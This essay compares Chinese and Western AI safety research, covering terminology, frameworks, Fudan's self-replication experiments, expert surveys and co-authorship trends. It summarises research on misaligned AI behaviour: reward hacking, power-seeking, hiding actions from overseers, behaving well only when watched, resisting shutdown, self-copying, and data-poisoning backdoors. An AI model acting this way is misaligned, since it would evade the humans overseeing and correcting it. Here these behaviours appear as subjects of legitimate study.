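The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", which complicates any count of Chinese speeches or papers about AI safety. A researcher who always translates it as "safety" will count officials who were talking about hackers as worried about rogue AI, and one who always translates it as "security" will miss some people who do worry about rogue AI.

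English-speaking researchers also conflate safety and security, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) tries to separate the two terms. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to stress national security and crime. The old and new names would be the same in a literal Chinese translation, because *anquan* means both safety and security. This ambiguity explains many misunderstandings, but it doesn't show that Chinese researchers hold different beliefs about AI.

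### The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary

Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), has tried to deal with such misunderstandings in its long-running dialogue with Brookings. The two teams met in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. They decided that each team would publish its own definitions for the other to read, and neither had to accept the other's wording.

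The American half is Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). Its original terms mainly covered weapons and military command, and it gained nine more in March 2025 and another in January 2026. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) recounts that the nine followed a session in Munich where the teams proposed 20 terms related to AI risk.

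The two entries for "loss of control" are similar. The American team describes people being unable to direct or oversee an AI system, perhaps because it is misaligned or can deceive people, improve itself or copy itself. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote the Chinese entry in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). He admits that Chinese writers have no established definition of the term as it applies to AI. He suggests that people have lost control when a system doesn't pursue the goals they intended, or when they can't effectively supervise it and intervene.

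But under "loss of control" Li also lists terrorists using a model to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or missiles, which most Western researchers would call misuse. In that case the model could be perfectly obedient, and people would have lost control of the knowledge. Li takes this example from China's official AI safety governance framework, which also includes a scenario in which AI becomes self-aware. Western alignment researchers usually leave self-awareness out of their descriptions of loss of control, because a system with the wrong goal might resist being switched off whether or not it was aware of anything. Two governments could therefore promise to prevent loss of control and each have partly different dangers in mind.

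Li also suggests that lawyers could apply two tests from international law to AI systems by analogy, an idea few machine learning researchers would think of. Under the first test, a state has "overall control" of an armed group if it pays for the group and plans its operations. Under the second, a state has "effective control" of a particular act only if there is proof that it ordered the act.

The American entry for "existential risk" is broader than the usual meaning. It covers an event that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of the world's population, or make at least half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable, even temporarily. AI safety researchers normally use the term for human extinction or something about as bad and as permanent. A safety researcher in California might well find Li's definition of loss of control more familiar than this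 American definition of existential risk.

The Chinese and American teams' descriptions of "trustworthy AI" differ politically in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). The Chinese team wrote that people should be able to understand and trace how an AI system reaches its decisions, that AI must always remain under human control, and that transparency must not harm national interests. The American team also wanted systems to be transparent, explainable and traceable, but did not limit transparency to protect national interests.

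Security specialists wrote the glossary, so it is mostly evidence of how they talk and is less useful as a guide to alignment research. The American half also has no entry for either "safety" or "security".

### The Peking University survey

Research papers are better evidence of what researchers mean. The most ambitious Chinese attempt to describe the whole field is *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), by Ji Jiaming, Yang Yaodong and colleagues. Peking University researchers led the work, with co-authors at universities abroad. The survey organises alignment around four properties an AI system should have, abbreviated as RICE.

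Robustness means that a system behaves as intended in unfamiliar situations and under attack. Interpretability means that people can understand how it reaches its decisions. Controllability means that people can direct and stop it, and ethicality means that it respects society's norms and values. If a hospital uses a chatbot to advise patients, robustness would keep it from recommending a dangerous dose in response to a strangely worded question. Interpretability would let engineers find out why it gave bad advice, and controllability would let the hospital turn it off.

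Ji and colleagues also explain how training can go wrong. Developers can't easily write down what they want, so they reward a substitute, such as a human rater's approval. The system may learn to win the reward without doing what they wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Or it may learn a goal that fits all its training examples but produces the wrong behavior in other situations. A more capable system with a wrong goal might then seek power, or hide what it is doing from the people checking it. As a remedy, Ji and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers train the system on better feedback, test and govern it, and use what they find in the next round of training.

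The four-part RICE scheme was new, but most of its contents will be familiar to readers of the Western literature. Western researchers had already described how a system might behave well only while people were watching. Much of the work on scalable oversight, which tries to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves, came from OpenAI and DeepMind. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley contributed some of the thinking about off switches. Ji and colleagues also compare RICE with Anthropic's aim of making models helpful, honest and harmless.

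For Haas's purposes, it doesn't matter where a belief came from as long as people now hold it. The survey is strong evidence that a leading Chinese group understands the usual Western account of why AI might be dangerous. It is weaker evidence that the group accepts every step, because people reviewing a literature have to describe ideas they may doubt. But Yang's laboratory also runs experiments on the problem, such as having a weaker model correct a stronger one. This suggests the group takes the danger seriously, since researchers seldom spend years on one they think is imaginary.

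Other Chinese groups use the same vocabulary. In early 2025, Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, highlighted new technical papers on scalable oversight and mechanistic interpretability, the detailed study of a model's inner workings. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published by Zeng Yi's group, is a set of tests for frontier risks. The group is affiliated with the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, among others. OpenAI popularized the term "superalignment" in 2023 as a name for aligning systems much smarter than people, and disbanded its superalignment team the following year.

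Ethicality is the property that researchers are most likely to interpret differently while appearing to agree. A researcher in Beijing and one in Berkeley could both want chatbots to respect society's norms, yet train them to give very different answers about Tiananmen Square.

### Red lines and yellow lines

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which they have since revised. Any developer's safety team could use its procedures to decide whether a new model needs more protection, or whether to release it at all.

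The procedure has six stages. Developers begin by identifying how a model could cause serious harm, through misuse, accidents, loss of control or damage to society as a whole. They then set thresholds. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is getting close. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. In the remaining stages, developers test the model, compare the results with the lines, put protections in place, and decide who in the company is responsible for the process.

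In biology, for example, one red line is a model making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. Developers look for early signs of this with standard tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skills. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight before work continues. If it crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict further development or release. Two of the recommended biology tests, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, come from American organisations, so Chinese researchers are relying on foreign measures of danger. Haas's third criterion requires this sort of shared standard.

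Besides a model's test scores, Tse and colleagues consider where people will use it, who might abuse it and how well society could cope. Their guide is for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can watch for abuse and cut people off, but it can't do that once people have their own copies. Tse and colleagues therefore want the warnings to go off earlier for open-weight models.

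They left loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse because they saw no substantial evidence that it does. This is surprising, since they stress elsewhere that nobody can take back an open-weight model, and a developer would want to do so if the model proved hard to control. Some Western supporters of open models would still agree with the omission.

The idea of a yellow line came partly from Western practice. In *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), researchers at Shanghai AI Lab proposed it as an addition to policies such as Anthropic's, which tie safety measures to a model's capabilities. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) reports that Western companies were already using red lines of their own.

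The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has two thresholds. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it could create an entirely new route to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The two frameworks are similar enough that someone who had worked with one could quickly learn the other.

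Chinese and Western safety frameworks cover somewhat different risks. OpenAI set formal thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In the same revision, it dropped persuasion from that list, saying it would handle the problem in other ways. The Shanghai framework has red lines for manipulation, but Google DeepMind also added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, so Western companies disagree about this too.

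The more important difference is who has to follow the rules. OpenAI wrote its framework for its own models and can delay a release because of it. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI wrote theirs largely as an example for others. A Chinese developer, Z.AI, helped write the guide for open-weight models, but that doesn't commit it to following the guide.

Shanghai AI Lab has at least applied the framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), its first test report, covered seven kinds of risk. None of the models it tested had crossed a red line, and none had reached a yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most had reached the yellow line for persuasion. Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the report under the same title in February 2026, and their tests included self-replication.

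### Fudan's self-replication tests

Self-replication, in which an AI system makes a working copy of itself, is central to the worry about loss of control, because switching off one computer won't help much if the system is already running on others. In December 2024, Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University released a preprint titled *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*.

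One research group built systems around two models that anyone could download, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, and tested whether each system could create a separate running copy of itself without human help. In ten attempts each, the system using Meta's model succeeded five times and the one using Alibaba's succeeded nine times. In 2025 the group reported a larger study in which 11 of 32 systems succeeded, including some that could run on a personal computer.

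Pan and colleagues at Fudan meant this as a challenge to OpenAI and Google, which had tested more capable models and rated the risk as low. They said they had followed the American companies' methods. Chinese researchers were therefore using a Western concept, and what they took to be a Western method, to argue that Western companies were wrong. This fits Haas's picture of a community whose members disagree but share a way of settling their disagreements.

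The title overstates the result, however. The researchers told the systems to copy themselves, so the result is no evidence that a system would try it unprompted. The model's files were already within reach, and nobody was trying to stop the model from copying them. A system that had escaped from its developer would also need to find computers elsewhere, pay for them and avoid being noticed. In April 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute released RepliBench, a test that breaks the problem into parts like these. The best models at the time could do many of the parts but seemed unable to complete the whole sequence. Models have improved a lot since then, so neither study is a good guide to what today's systems can do.

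Even within Shanghai, researchers disagree about what counts as crossing a red line. Pan's group at Fudan announced in December 2024 that AI had crossed one, but seven months later Shanghai AI Lab reported that none of the models it tested had. Fudan counted a model successfully copying itself on a machine set up to allow it, while the Lab reserves the term for an unacceptable outcome. The Lab's use of the term may be closer to OpenAI's than to Fudan's.

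### What experts say in public

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) compares public statements by scientists, officials and advisers in the two countries. Wasil and Durgin first searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence and used the results to find other terms, such as those for "existential risk" and "alignment". They then looked for similar statements in the United States, mainly from politicians and from experts giving evidence to Congress.

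Wasil and Durgin found the same fears in China and the United States. Scientists at Peking University had written that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself more capable, would be catastrophic by default. Fang Binxing, a computer scientist known for helping build China's internet censorship system, had warned about AI that harms people to protect its own existence. On the American side, Wasil and Durgin quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on the threat to humanity. They also quote Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal but was speaking to a US Senate committee, on loss of control.

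Wasil and Durgin's work shows that the ideas exist in both countries, but not how common they are. They searched for people who acknowledged extreme risks, so they could not find out how many experts dismiss those risks. They also grouped scientists with politicians, who may repeat a phrase without much idea of the theory behind it. They say that their method was subjective and that they did not aim to be comprehensive.

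Similar collections have the same weakness. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a statement by Zeng Yi that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. MIRI campaigns against building superintelligence and has an obvious reason to look for Chinese allies. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* is more helpful for judging whether the speakers believe what they say. Its sources are mostly in Chinese, and many are speeches to domestic audiences, where a scientist has little to gain from repeating Western views on AI safety.

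A survey of what representative samples of Chinese and Western safety researchers understand by the main terms would be much better than any of these, but none seems to have been published. The best available alternative is to compare the apparent gap between the two groups with the disagreement among AI experts in general, which is large.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Of these, 63 per cent had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same things, such as staying switched on. This is one of the basic arguments for taking loss of control seriously. The figure was 58 per cent for scalable oversight and 33 per cent for the alignment problem.

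The experts fell roughly into two camps. One saw future AI as a tool that people could control, and the other saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Field asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement with a set of statements. For "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", safety researchers averaged 1.29 and other academics 2.93. For the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks, the averages were 1.57 and 3.27. Even so, 77 per cent of all respondents thought that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks.

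These numbers are rough. Field emailed 1,090 people and only about one in ten replied, and people with strong views on AI risk may have been more likely to reply. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Field writes in his abstract that just 21 per cent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, which is hard to reconcile with his other figures, in which 37 per cent knew at least a little about it.

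Still, the gap between safety researchers and other AI experts is probably too wide to be the result of a small sample. Field took some of his safety terms from a review by Ji and colleagues, almost certainly the Peking University survey, so Ji and colleagues know ideas that most of Field's experts did not. Field grouped people by career, so his results can't show whether country matters as well. For technical terms, a person's speciality probably matters more than their country, but testing this would require running the survey in both countries.

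### Shared, translated and different concepts

Chinese and Western researchers share the concepts of reward hacking, interpretability, scalable oversight and self-replication. Both groups use these concepts in their research and can tell when a result from the other group counts against their own work. Technical researchers in both groups also share the concept of loss of control. Chinese policy writers have borrowed the term more recently, and Li's glossary entry shows that they may stretch it to cover terrorists as well as machines that disobey instructions.

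Chinese and Western researchers may mean different things by "value alignment". The 2025 CAICT report that Ding translated lists "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of fast-improving models, and cites German research on how people get round a chatbot's safeguards. In a Western paper, the phrase would suggest a system whose goals differ from its developers' intentions. But the report's affiliations include the Ministry of Public Security, and a police official might use the same phrase for a chatbot that criticises the Party. Ding also noticed that CAICT's tests had narrowed. In 2024 they covered appeals for power and hostility to humanity, but the results for early 2025 were only about models making things up.

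The clearest difference is over political content. In its standard for generative AI, TC260 told companies to be careful with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. It also listed content that violates "core socialist values" as a main risk, including anything that harms the nation's image or incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Companies must suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row, or five times in a day. Wasil and Durgin consider these rules a notable difference from the American discussion.

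Chinese officials regard AI safety as content security, which they see as part of keeping society stable. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the state's view are "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies. That criticism is fair, because a chatbot that won't discuss a chemical leak for fear of causing unrest protects only the officials responsible. Western companies also train chatbots to refuse some legal speech, and often call this safety, but they don't generally treat criticism of the government as a hazard.

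It is hard to know how many Chinese researchers share the official view. Shanghai AI Lab's FLAMES test includes Chinese values such as harmony, and CAICT checks for breaches of public order. A lab whose models must pass such checks has a practical reason to build tests for them, whatever its staff believe. Neither RICE nor the Shanghai framework's list of red lines has a separate heading for political loyalty, although ethicality or manipulation could cover it.

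Dong Ting, writing for Tsinghua CISS in September 2025, thinks that each power promotes the terms that suit it, since nobody can yet prove which AI risk is greatest. In Dong's account, American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents Silicon Valley as both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it. Dong also says that Europeans talk about ethics because they are good at regulation, and that Chinese officials call AI safety a global public good because they don't want a few countries to run it. Dong has a point about diplomacy, but the argument applies less well to technical work, where a self-replication test will give the same result whatever the motives of the people running it.

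Sometimes researchers combine the two vocabularies. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led a report for a Chinese state-backed forum that warned about misuse in "CBRN and missile domains", according to AI Safety in China. CBRN is the usual Western abbreviation for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and missiles are on the list in China's official framework. The two sides' political concerns would be much harder to combine. A Chinese laboratory and a Western one can compare their results on biological weapons without agreeing about free speech, but only if they report those results separately from any on political content. An overall "safety" score that also rises when a model avoids political subjects would be no use to the Western laboratory.

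## How often do Chinese and Western researchers write AI safety papers together?

China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, but most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. No one seems to have published a count of how often Chinese and Western researchers work together on alignment or loss of control. Existing counts cover a much wider range of subjects.

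### How much each country publishes

The best national totals come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. For 2019 to 2024, it counted 11,829 AI safety articles with at least one author at an American institution and 6,772 with at least one at a Chinese institution. Germany came third with 2,588 and Britain fourth with 2,471. An article with authors in both America and China counts toward both countries' totals, so adding them would count it twice.

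The number of articles involving Chinese institutions rose by 365 per cent between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66 per cent for American institutions.

American and Chinese articles are about equally likely to be highly cited. American authors worked on 1,643 of the articles on ETO's highly cited list and Chinese authors on 916, in each case about 14 per cent of the country's total. The average American article still has more citations, with 48 compared to 36 for the average Chinese article. Most of that difference comes from the highly cited articles, which average 235 citations for the United States and 172 for China.

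Tsinghua University ranks second in the world by number of AI safety articles, with 588 to Carnegie Mellon's 646. It ranks first by number of highly cited articles, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126, though Carnegie Mellon's have more than twice as many citations on average. Among companies, Tencent published 162 articles, Alibaba 125 and Meta 124, even though Chinese companies rarely publish safety results for their own models.

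### What counts as AI safety in these figures

ETO counts an average of more than 1,100 Chinese AI safety articles a year, whereas Concordia AI found about 130 on frontier safety in 13 months. Most of the difference comes from ETO's broader definition.

To build the category, ETO trained a machine learning model to find articles about anything commonly linked to AI safety or security. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that it chose a very broad definition because no single one is authoritative. The model sometimes includes articles that don't belong, so ETO describes the totals as estimates. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists some of the prominent clusters of work in an earlier edition, including data poisoning (corrupting the examples a system learns from), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias, and ways of detecting inputs unlike those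 in a system's training data. Researchers can work on any of these topics without considering loss of control.

ETO counts only articles with English titles and abstracts, which leaves out work published solely in Chinese. This makes China's total too low. It probably also overstates the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors, because a paper with an American co-author will almost always be in English, while one that only Chinese colleagues are likely to read may not be.

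Comparing one edition of the data with the next is also risky. The share of American authors fell from 40 per cent in the edition for 2017–2022 to 30 per cent in the one for 2018–2023 and 21 per cent in the one for 2019–2024, while China's share was 12 per cent in all three. A change in the data or in ETO's methods probably explains much of the fall, because the number of American articles also dropped between the last two editions, from about 13,500 (30 per cent of roughly 45,000) to 11,829. In a growing field, the total shouldn't shrink when a later year replaces an earlier one.

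### Joint papers on AI safety

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines how often American AI safety researchers publish with people in each foreign country. China overtook Britain as the most frequent partner in 2017 and stayed ahead through 2022. The analysis leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. A large majority of the American research has no international co-authors.

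ETO's *Documentation* for its data on cross-border research gives the example of an article by people at New York University, Oxford and Peking University, which counts as one American–British paper, one American–Chinese paper and one Chinese–British paper. The count is the same whether the Peking author designed the whole experiment or checked one table. ETO also leaves out any pair of countries with fewer than 25 joint papers in a year, because errors in the data could account for so small a number. If Chinese researchers wrote 20 safety papers a year with colleagues in a smaller Western country, ETO's data would not include them.

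A count based on institutions can also miss personal ties or exaggerate them. If a Chinese scientist moves to Berkeley and keeps writing with her former classmates in Beijing, their papers count as cross-border, but papers she writes only with other Chinese scientists in California do not. A professor with posts in both countries could write a paper that is counted as joint without working with anybody abroad. Papers from ByteDance and Microsoft are even harder to classify because both companies have teams in both countries.

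### Why the largest partner may not be the closest

A country that publishes a lot will have many joint papers with almost every other country. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) gives an example from 2021, when researchers in Italy wrote 198 AI papers with colleagues in France and researchers in Tunisia wrote 52. Those papers made up about 5 per cent of Italy's international work but almost 15 per cent of Tunisia's, so France was a much more important partner for Tunisia than for Italy.

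Salton's measure, named after the computer scientist Gerard Salton, is one way to adjust for size. It divides the number of joint papers by the square root of the product of the two countries' totals:

Salton's measure = joint papers ÷ √(country A's papers × country B's papers)

ETO counted 11,829 American and 6,772 Chinese articles for 2019–2024. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 of them had both American and Chinese authors. The score would be 1,000 divided by the square root of 11,829 × 6,772 (about 8,950), or about 0.11. This is the geometric mean, a kind of average, of the 1,000 articles' shares of the American total (8 per cent) and the Chinese total (15 per cent).

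A score of 1 would mean that two countries wrote all their papers together. Because the United States has more papers than China, the two could score at most about 0.76, even if every Chinese paper had an American co-author.

Suppose British researchers had written 700 papers with Americans. Britain's total is only 2,471, so its score with the United States would be about 0.13. China would be America's largest partner, but Britain would be a closer one for its size. Bucknall and colleagues found that China ranks first, but that could be true whether China or Britain is the closer partner for its size.

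Salton's measure is also useful for judging trends. From 2019 to 2024, annual output grew by a factor of about 1.66 in the United States and 4.65 in China. The square root of the product of those numbers is about 2.8, so joint papers had to nearly triple over the period to keep the measure steady. If joint papers had only doubled, the measure would have fallen. Their share of American research would have risen slightly, but their share of Chinese research would have fallen by more than half.

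### The trend in AI research as a whole

Studies of AI research in general cover far more papers and use better measures, though most of those papers are unrelated to safety. According to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025), American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries. Britain and Australia were China's next most frequent partners.

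At first, American–Chinese collaboration may also have declined less in AI than in other sciences. Joint American–Chinese papers across all subjects fell by 5 per cent in 2021, according to a Japanese government report, while international papers in general rose by 7 per cent. ETO checked the figures for AI and found no such fall. WIRED found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, which is just under 3 per cent. The share must be higher among papers with an author at an American or Chinese institution, because the 5,290 include papers from everywhere else.

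Studies that adjust for size are much less encouraging. Gallo and colleagues analysed almost two million AI articles from 1990 to 2021. For each year, they checked whether pairs of countries worked together more or less often than in random networks where every country kept, on average, its real number of partners and joint papers. In 2017–2021, the United States had significantly strong ties with 46 countries and China with 17, mostly neighbours or countries with historical links to it. The United States and China did not have a significantly strong tie with each other. The number of papers they wrote together grew after 2000 but fell further and further below the number expected from the random networks.

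Citations between the two countries followed the same pattern. This matters for Haas's criterion of shared tests of validity, because researchers who stop reading one another will struggle to keep common standards. AI safety may be an exception, since Chinese safety researchers draw heavily on Western work and use some American tests.

Gallo and colleagues conclude that China and the United States are holding back from working together. They may be right, but their random networks don't account for distance or language, which could keep collaboration below the predicted level even without political rivalry. The gap between predicted and actual collaboration also began to widen in the early 2000s, long before either government tried to discourage joint AI research. As Chinese universities grew, their researchers had many more good potential partners at home, which would reduce the foreign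 share of their work even if relations stayed good.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the turning point later. They studied 1.4 million publications and found that collaboration peaked in 2017–2021, followed by "strategic bifurcation" in 2022–2025. They argue that political intervention and industrial strategy increasingly drive changes in collaboration. Their article is itself a cross-border collaboration between a lead author in Sydney and three co-authors at Chinese institutions. The two studies may disagree about timing because they measured collaboration differently, but both describe a network that is splitting around two centres. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* describes a similar separation across a wider range of technologies.

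Gallo and colleagues found that Britain and Germany had become closer to the United States and more distant from China, while France, Italy, the Netherlands and Canada had moved closer to both. A safety researcher in Montreal or Paris may therefore be better placed to work with people in both Beijing and California than one in London, where much of the contact between senior scientists takes place.

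### Is alignment research as collaborative as other safety research?

These trends may not apply directly to AI safety, because branches of AI differ in how their researchers collaborate. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, examined 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences and found a different pattern of collaboration in each of five branches. In machine learning, for example, international work was concentrated among fewer partners.

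Different kinds of safety research probably vary just as much. Fairness appears to be one of the areas where Chinese researchers contribute relatively less. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts 389 papers on AI bias with American authors and 60 with Chinese authors, a ratio of more than six to one. In ETO's much broader category the ratio is less than two to one. The datasets are too different for an exact comparison, but Chinese researchers must contribute relatively more to other topics in ETO's category, such as attacks on models and defences against them. *Whose fairness?* also reports that collaboration on bias is mainly among a few Western countries, so probably relatively few of the fairness papers in ETO's totals were written jointly with Chinese researchers.

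Researchers who study fairness also tend not to study alignment. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from 12 conferences. About 45 per cent were purely about safety, 46 per cent purely about ethics, and the rest about both. Around 83 per cent of co-author links were within one category, and 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between safety and ethics.

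The division is less clear among individual researchers. Of those with at least two papers, half had work in both categories or a paper that combined them. Still, Roytburg and Miller's results mean that a count of joint papers covering both fields is a poor measure of collaboration in either one. For example, if researchers in Shanghai and Chicago wrote many papers together on biased hiring software, the number of joint "AI safety" papers would rise even if no alignment researchers had worked together.

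Joint work is likely to be more common on robustness and privacy than on loss of control, because universities have studied those topics for longer and researchers can often do the experiments with public data and small models. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) is a typical robustness paper. Its authors were at Xidian University, Fudan University and the University of Illinois, among others, and they needed no confidential information from a frontier company. An attacker can create a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, by adding corrupted examples to the model's training data. The researchers noticed that models learn such examples unusually quickly, so their method picks out the quickly learned examples and then trains the model to forget them.

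Alignment research on the most capable systems is harder to share. Companies own those systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. A researcher at Anthropic can study the inside of a model that a professor in Beijing isn't allowed to use. Open-weight models reduce this problem because researchers in China and the US can experiment on identical copies. They can also repeat one another's experiments without being in contact, so they may share methods even if they don't write papers together.

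Chinese and Western researchers have written some joint papers on alignment and loss of control. The Peking University alignment survey had co-authors at Carnegie Mellon and Cambridge. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI R&D* (2025) addresses the central worry about loss of control more directly, proposing minimum safeguards for companies that use AI agents to speed up AI research. Its authors include a Tsinghua researcher, staff of the Safe AI Forum, and Pan Xudong, whose group at Fudan ran the self-replication tests.

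Both of these papers are about ideas and policy, and a joint experiment would be better evidence for Haas's criterion of shared tests of validity. The *Bare Minimum* paper also depended on people whose job is to connect Chinese and Western scientists. Three papers are too few to show how common joint work is in any part of the field, but it would be surprising if Chinese and Western researchers worked together as much on loss of control as on backdoor defence.

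### Barriers to working together

A researcher who wants to work with someone in a rival country usually has to go through security screening first. Bucknall and colleagues describe a typical process in which researchers consider whether anyone could misuse the results, whether their collaborators have military links, and what the political environment is like where the collaborators work. They may also have to check names and institutions against sanctions lists and consult the US Commerce Control List, which covers items subject to export rules, such as some encryption software. None of this forbids a joint paper on alignment, but a young researcher who can find an equally good partner at their own institution may well decide that the paperwork isn't worth it.

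American export controls generally exempt research that people intend to publish openly, so two professors can usually write a paper together without a licence. They may need one to share controlled equipment or unpublished technical information. The rules are stricter for organisations on the Entity List, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Chinese researchers must also follow their own government's rules on sending important data abroad.

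Fear has probably also discouraged people. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to investigations of Chinese researchers at American universities. Gallo and colleagues note that it was heavily criticized. Even a scientist who had followed every rule could reasonably conclude that a foreign co-author was a risk to her career. In Europe, political tension has also led joint laboratories to close and governments to scrutinize exchanges more closely, according to MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China.

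Visa rules can prevent Chinese and Western researchers from meeting. In 2020 the United States barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that it associated with the Chinese military. The ban affects future papers more than current ones, since doctoral students often keep writing with their supervisors after they return home. Chinese researchers may also be unsure whether they can enter the United States in time for a conference.

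Conferences and publishers must also follow sanctions law, and they sometimes overreact. In 2019, after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large publisher and conference organiser, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers. It reversed the decision within days, after American officials clarified the rules. For Haas's purposes this was worse than a customs delay, because a field whose members can't review one another's papers will struggle to maintain common standards of evidence.

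The effect of these barriers is hard to measure. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) points out that co-authorship reflects government policy only indirectly and after a delay. If a professor turned down a Chinese partner in 2024, the paper they would have written together might not have come out until 2026. Nobody can count the papers that people decided not to write, and anyone comparing the years before and after a new rule must also account for the pandemic and the growth of Chinese universities.

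The barriers probably harm research. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues found that Chinese and American researchers do more influential AI work when they collaborate (*China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*). The benefit may be smaller than it looks, since the best researchers in each country are the most likely to have friends in the other, and they would write influential papers anyway. But the finding is still a reason to think governments lose something by discouraging joint work.

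### Which safety research is risky to share?

Governments have legitimate reasons to worry about some kinds of joint safety research. Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers: joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm. Existing screening rules cover technology in general and don't help much in judging these dangers for a particular AI project.

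The first two dangers arise because safety and capability often improve together. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, was meant partly to make models safer, but it also made them much more useful. In their British-led paper on the risks of working with rivals, Bucknall and colleagues rely on a paper about this technique by Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University, which shows that knowledge can cross borders without co-authorship.

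They apply the four dangers to four areas of research and consider two of them, verification and shared protocols, easier to cooperate on than the others. Verification means checking whether a claim about an AI system is true. For example, a verification method might confirm or refute a company's claim that it trained a model on a particular set of data. This would reveal less than working out from scratch what data the company had used. Verification seldom makes a model more capable, and both sides are more likely to trust a method that they developed together. However, inspectors visiting a data centre might learn about its hardware and security, or one side might hide a flaw in the method that let it cheat later. Publishing the code and paying people to find flaws would reduce the second risk.

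Protocols are written procedures, such as a company's safety framework or a common definition of an AI incident. The people who draft them mostly record what both sides already know, so they have little need to share secrets. The main risk is political, because governments and companies often try to shape international standards to suit themselves, and scientific quality can suffer. The similarity between the Shanghai framework and OpenAI's suggests that the two sides already agree on much.

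Infrastructure is riskier because it has so many uses. A shared computing cluster could run safety experiments that no university could afford, but it could also train a dangerous model, and a partner might tamper with it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a rival might gain only a limited advantage, since everyone using the cluster could see what the others were doing. This is plausible for a cluster but less so for software, which a partner can copy and use in private. Bucknall and colleagues are less worried about platforms for running tests, such as Britain's Inspect, which probably reveal little about a country's existing systems.

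The danger of working together varies most for evaluations. Two countries could share a test for false or biased answers with little danger, but a joint test of whether a model can attack power stations might require both to reveal how well they defend their own. Testers also need methods for getting a model to perform at its best, or they could underestimate it. Sharing these methods could directly help a rival. The instruction to "think step by step", for example, began as one such method and worked so well that developers adopted it.

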